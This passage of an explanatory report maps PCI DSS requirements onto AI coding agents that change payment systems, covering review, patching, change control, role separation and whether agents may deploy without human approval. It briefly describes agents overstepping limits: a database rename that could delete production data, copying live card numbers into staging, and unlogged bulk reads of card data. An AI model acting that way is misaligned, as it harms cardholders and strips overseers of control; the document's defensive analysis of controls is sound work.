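| 6.3: manage known flaws | Dependency checks and a software bill of materials | Follow new disclosures and install patches on time |
| 6.5.1: control changes | Tests, approvals and saved plans | Assess security impact and cover direct commands |
| 6.5.3 and 6.5.4: separate environments and roles | Separate credentials and deployment approval | Find any databases or passwords that environments share |
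| 7 and 8: limit access and identify users | A separate account and short-lived tokens for the agent | Review accounts regularly |
| 10: log and monitor access | Deployment and approval logs | Log access that bypasses the gates, including reads |
| 11.3: scan for vulnerabilities | Scans before deployment | Scan running systems every quarter and after significant changes |

### Code review by people or by tools

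Under Requirement 6.2.3, a company must review its own software for flaws before release, using people, automated tools or both. If people do the review, Requirement 6.2.3.1 says the reviewer must know about secure coding and must not be the code's author. Management must also approve the code before release. Anyone with formal responsibility for releases counts as management, even if they aren't a senior manager, provided they neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

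A branch rule that requires one approval therefore isn't enough for a manual review. The company could get management approval later by making a release manager the required reviewer for the production environment.

The standard doesn't specify who the author is when an agent writes the code. On a literal reading, the agent is the author, so the engineer who requested the payments query could review it, which would defeat much of the purpose of an independent review. If the company counts the engineer as an author too, it needs two other people, one to review the query and one to approve its release.

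These conditions don't apply to a purely automated review, so a company that uses human reviewers faces more procedural requirements than one that relies on a scanner. An automated review must still check that the code follows secure coding guidelines and look for both existing and emerging kinds of flaw. An assessor could reasonably question a review that consisted of one static scan, because such scans often fail to detect missing permission checks.

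The requirement's guidance describes code review as tiring and recommends small reviews and attention to reviewers' workloads. But at the company He and colleagues studied, the number of requests per reviewer about doubled and changes grew larger. Such a company could have a named reviewer for every change and still have a weak control.

### Known flaws and running systems

Under Requirement 6.3.1, a company must follow industry sources for newly disclosed flaws and rank those flaws by risk. Vulnerability scans alone do not meet this requirement. Under Requirement 6.3.2, the company must also keep an inventory of its own software and the third-party components inside it. If the pipeline saves a software bill of materials for each image, the inventory will include the agent's caching package without anyone having to remember it.

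Under Requirement 6.3.3, the company must install patches for critical flaws within a month of release. The company sets its own deadlines for other patches, and the guidance gives the example of 60 days for high-risk flaws and 90 for the others. A company that ranked October's two PHP flaws as critical had until about 21 November to install the fixes. Attackers had started exploiting the flaws before the fixes came out, so a company could have met the deadline and still been exposed for a month.

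A gate can't enforce this deadline by itself, because an image that nobody changes never goes back through the pipeline. If the company checks its deployed software against newly disclosed vulnerabilities every day, a match should trigger a new release.

Deployment gates also don't replace scans of running systems. Requirement 11.3 covers internal and external vulnerability scans, and the standard's guidance on changes refers to scanning every quarter and after significant changes. Scanning a payments image before deployment can't detect a network port that someone later opens on the server. Since March 2025, Requirement 6.4.2 has also required public web applications to have protection that continually detects and prevents attacks, such as a web application firewall. Deployment gates don't provide this protection because they run before the application receives customer requests.

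### The payments change under Requirement 6.5.1

Requirement 6.5.1 covers changes to all system components in production, so it applies to the database rename and to any command an agent runs directly. PCI SSC's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) makes clear that changes to firewalls and other network controls follow the same process. An assessor tests the process by picking recent changes and tracing them back to their records. The records for the payments change might look like this:

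| Required element | Payments change | Supporting record |
|---|---|---|
| Reason and description | Daily totals load slowly, so the agent changes a query, adds a caching package and renames the database | Ticket, code changes and infrastructure plan |
| Security impact | The cache creates a second copy of payment data, and the rename could delete the original | Assessment by someone who knows the data |
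| Approval by authorised parties | The release manager approves the code and the data's owner approves the plan | Approvals tied to the commit, image and plan |
| Tests that the change does not harm security | One shop asks for another's totals and gets an error | Test results for that commit |
| Tests of the company's own code against common attacks | A malicious shop name does not alter the database command | Code scan and a test of the running application |
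| A way back to a secure state | The company can restore the old image, empty the cache and recover the database | Rehearsed rollback and restore procedures |

Gates help least with assessing a change's security impact. A test or scan is unlikely to reveal that the company now also stores card data in the cache. If the cached results include card numbers, the cache must meet the standard's storage rules, and the company must add it to its data-flow diagram. The agent can draft the assessment, but a person should compare it with the code and the plan.

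The last element requires a return to a *secure* state, which may not be the previous version. Suppose the new payments image also contains October's PHP fixes. Rolling back to the old image would restore the slow but correct query, but also two critical flaws. The company would need a third image with the old query and the new PHP. It would also need to empty the cache separately, because replacing the image may not clear it.

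Under Requirement 6.5.2, the company must confirm after a significant change that every applicable PCI DSS requirement is in place on the new or changed systems. For example, if Terraform had replaced the payments database, the new one might lack the old one's logging or access restrictions even after the company had restored the data.

### Separate environments, roles and accounts

Under Requirement 6.5.3, test environments must be separate from production, and access controls must enforce the separation. SaaStr used one database for development and production, which would have failed this requirement if the database had been in scope.

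Requirement 6.5.5 bars live card numbers from test environments unless those environments have the full protection of the cardholder data environment. A month of old transactions makes a good hidden test for the agent's query, and loading a recent backup is a good way to rehearse a restore. Before doing either, a payments company must replace the card numbers or protect the test environment to the same standard as production. An agent that copied production records into staging to reproduce a bug could break this rule without changing anything in production.

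Requirement 6.5.4 calls for separate roles in the production and pre-production environments so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production. According to the guidance, two people would then have to collude to hide something. Two agents that answer to the same engineer don't provide that protection, even if one writes the change and the other deploys it. A small team whose members have several roles can use other procedures that provide the same accountability.

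Under Requirement 7, every account should have only the access its work requires. The company must review the access of people's accounts at least every six months, and that of application and system accounts at an interval it sets through a risk analysis. An agent that uses an engineer's account can miss a proper review, because the reviewer will check whether the access suits the engineer's job, which it probably does, and not whether the agent needs it.

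Requirement 8 deals with identifying users, and Requirement 10 with logging and monitoring all access to systems and cardholder data. The gates' own logs are too narrow for Requirement 10 because they only record changes. If the agent reads 10,000 card numbers while investigating the slow query, the gates don't record it, so the database's access log has to.

### Do signed artefacts count?

A company can use signed builds and provenance to show an assessor that the image in production came from the commit that the reviewers approved, although the PCI DSS requirements on code review, known flaws and change control do not mention either one.

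PCI DSS requires integrity checks for scripts that run in a customer's browser on a payment page. Under Requirement 6.4.3, the company must confirm that each script is authorised, assure its integrity and keep an inventory with a written reason for each one. The guidance suggests sub-resource integrity as one method, where the browser compares a script's digest with the expected value before running it. If an agent added an analytics script to the checkout page, all three duties would apply. A signature on the payments image would not cover that script if the page loaded it from another company's server.

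### May an agent deploy without a person?

The binding text of Requirement 6.5.1 calls for documented approval by "authorized parties", but does not specify whether each change needs its own approval or whether a program can give approval. The accompanying guidance refers to individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand a change's impact.

PCI SSC published AI principles on 11 September 2025. It describes them as guidance only, although they start with a reminder that AI systems must meet all applicable PCI requirements. Under the principles, AI may write, test and deploy software as individual steps, but "the entirety of the creation and deployment pipeline should not be fully automated". AI also should not give management-level approvals, because it cannot accept responsibility, but it can inform a person's decision and carry it out afterwards. In the principles' example of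 an AI system that installs patches, a person's authorisation can range from blanket approval to separate approval for each machine, depending on a risk analysis.

In October 2026, PCI SSC added *Security Considerations for AI Systems* to its guidance. Pogorelec (2026), in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions*, reports that a person can approve each task, or the AI can carry out authorised actions under monitoring. If the AI works under monitoring, the company should define which actions are permitted, when approval is needed, what triggers a shutdown and how to reverse changes. For agents that can access unencrypted card data, the guidance calls for explicit human approval of any action involving that data.

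This document isn't binding either. Malone, in *Just Published*, calls it an information supplement, and under the standard such supplements do not replace or extend any requirement. *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (IT Business Net, 2026) reports PCI SSC's statement that the official standard takes precedence wherever the two differ.

| Question | Standard (binding) | AI principles, 2025 (guidance) | AI guidance, October 2026 |
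|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve each change? | Not specified | No; approval can be blanket or specific, depending on risk | No, but yes for actions on unencrypted card data |
| Can AI give management approval? | Defines management as an individual | No | A suitable person remains responsible |
| Can the whole chain run without a person? | Not specified | No | A suitable person remains responsible |

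These texts can be read in two ways. Under the more permissive reading, an authorised person approves a class of changes in advance, automated tools review the code, and the gate deploys any change that fits the class. The advance approval counts as the documented approval, and the person who gave it oversees the process. This reading fits the binding text and the October guidance on monitored autonomy.

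On the strict reading, somebody must consider each change. Requirement 6.5.1 includes the reason for a change and its security impact, and an assessor checks every element for each change in the sample. Someone giving a blanket approval cannot understand the impact of changes that the agent has not yet written. The principles' patching example gives this reading some support, because a software supplier has normally written and tested the patch before the AI installs it. Letting an agent write a new payments query and release it under a blanket approval after automated review goes much further than installing a supplier's patch.

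The permissive reading seems reasonable for narrow, repeatable actions such as a rehearsed rollback or an update to a help page, but it is weak for new code that handles card data. The payments change should therefore wait for a person to approve it, and the rename would need a person's approval even if the database held no card numbers.

A company that uses standing approvals should record who gave each one, what it covers, the risk analysis behind it and when it expires. It also needs a way to produce the reason, impact and test results for every change that goes through. The standard's customised approach may be another option, since it lets a company meet a requirement's objective by its own method. The objective of requirement 6.5.1 is to track, authorise and evaluate all changes and avoid unintended effects on security. Malone's list of announcements includes new guidance on this approach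 from June 2026.

The October guidance also recommends against giving one AI system access to sensitive data, a way to communicate externally and unrestricted input from untrusted sources all at once. The payments agent would have all three if it could read card data, browse package documentation and send requests to the internet. The company could let one agent research packages without access to card data, and another work on the query without access to the internet. Pogorelec reports that the guidance calls for independent controls, such as network isolation, to enforce these limits.

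The company should discuss unattended deployment with its assessor and acquirer before starting, because the standard leaves the main question open. If an assessor rejected the arrangement a year later, it would be too late to have a person approve the changes before they reached production.
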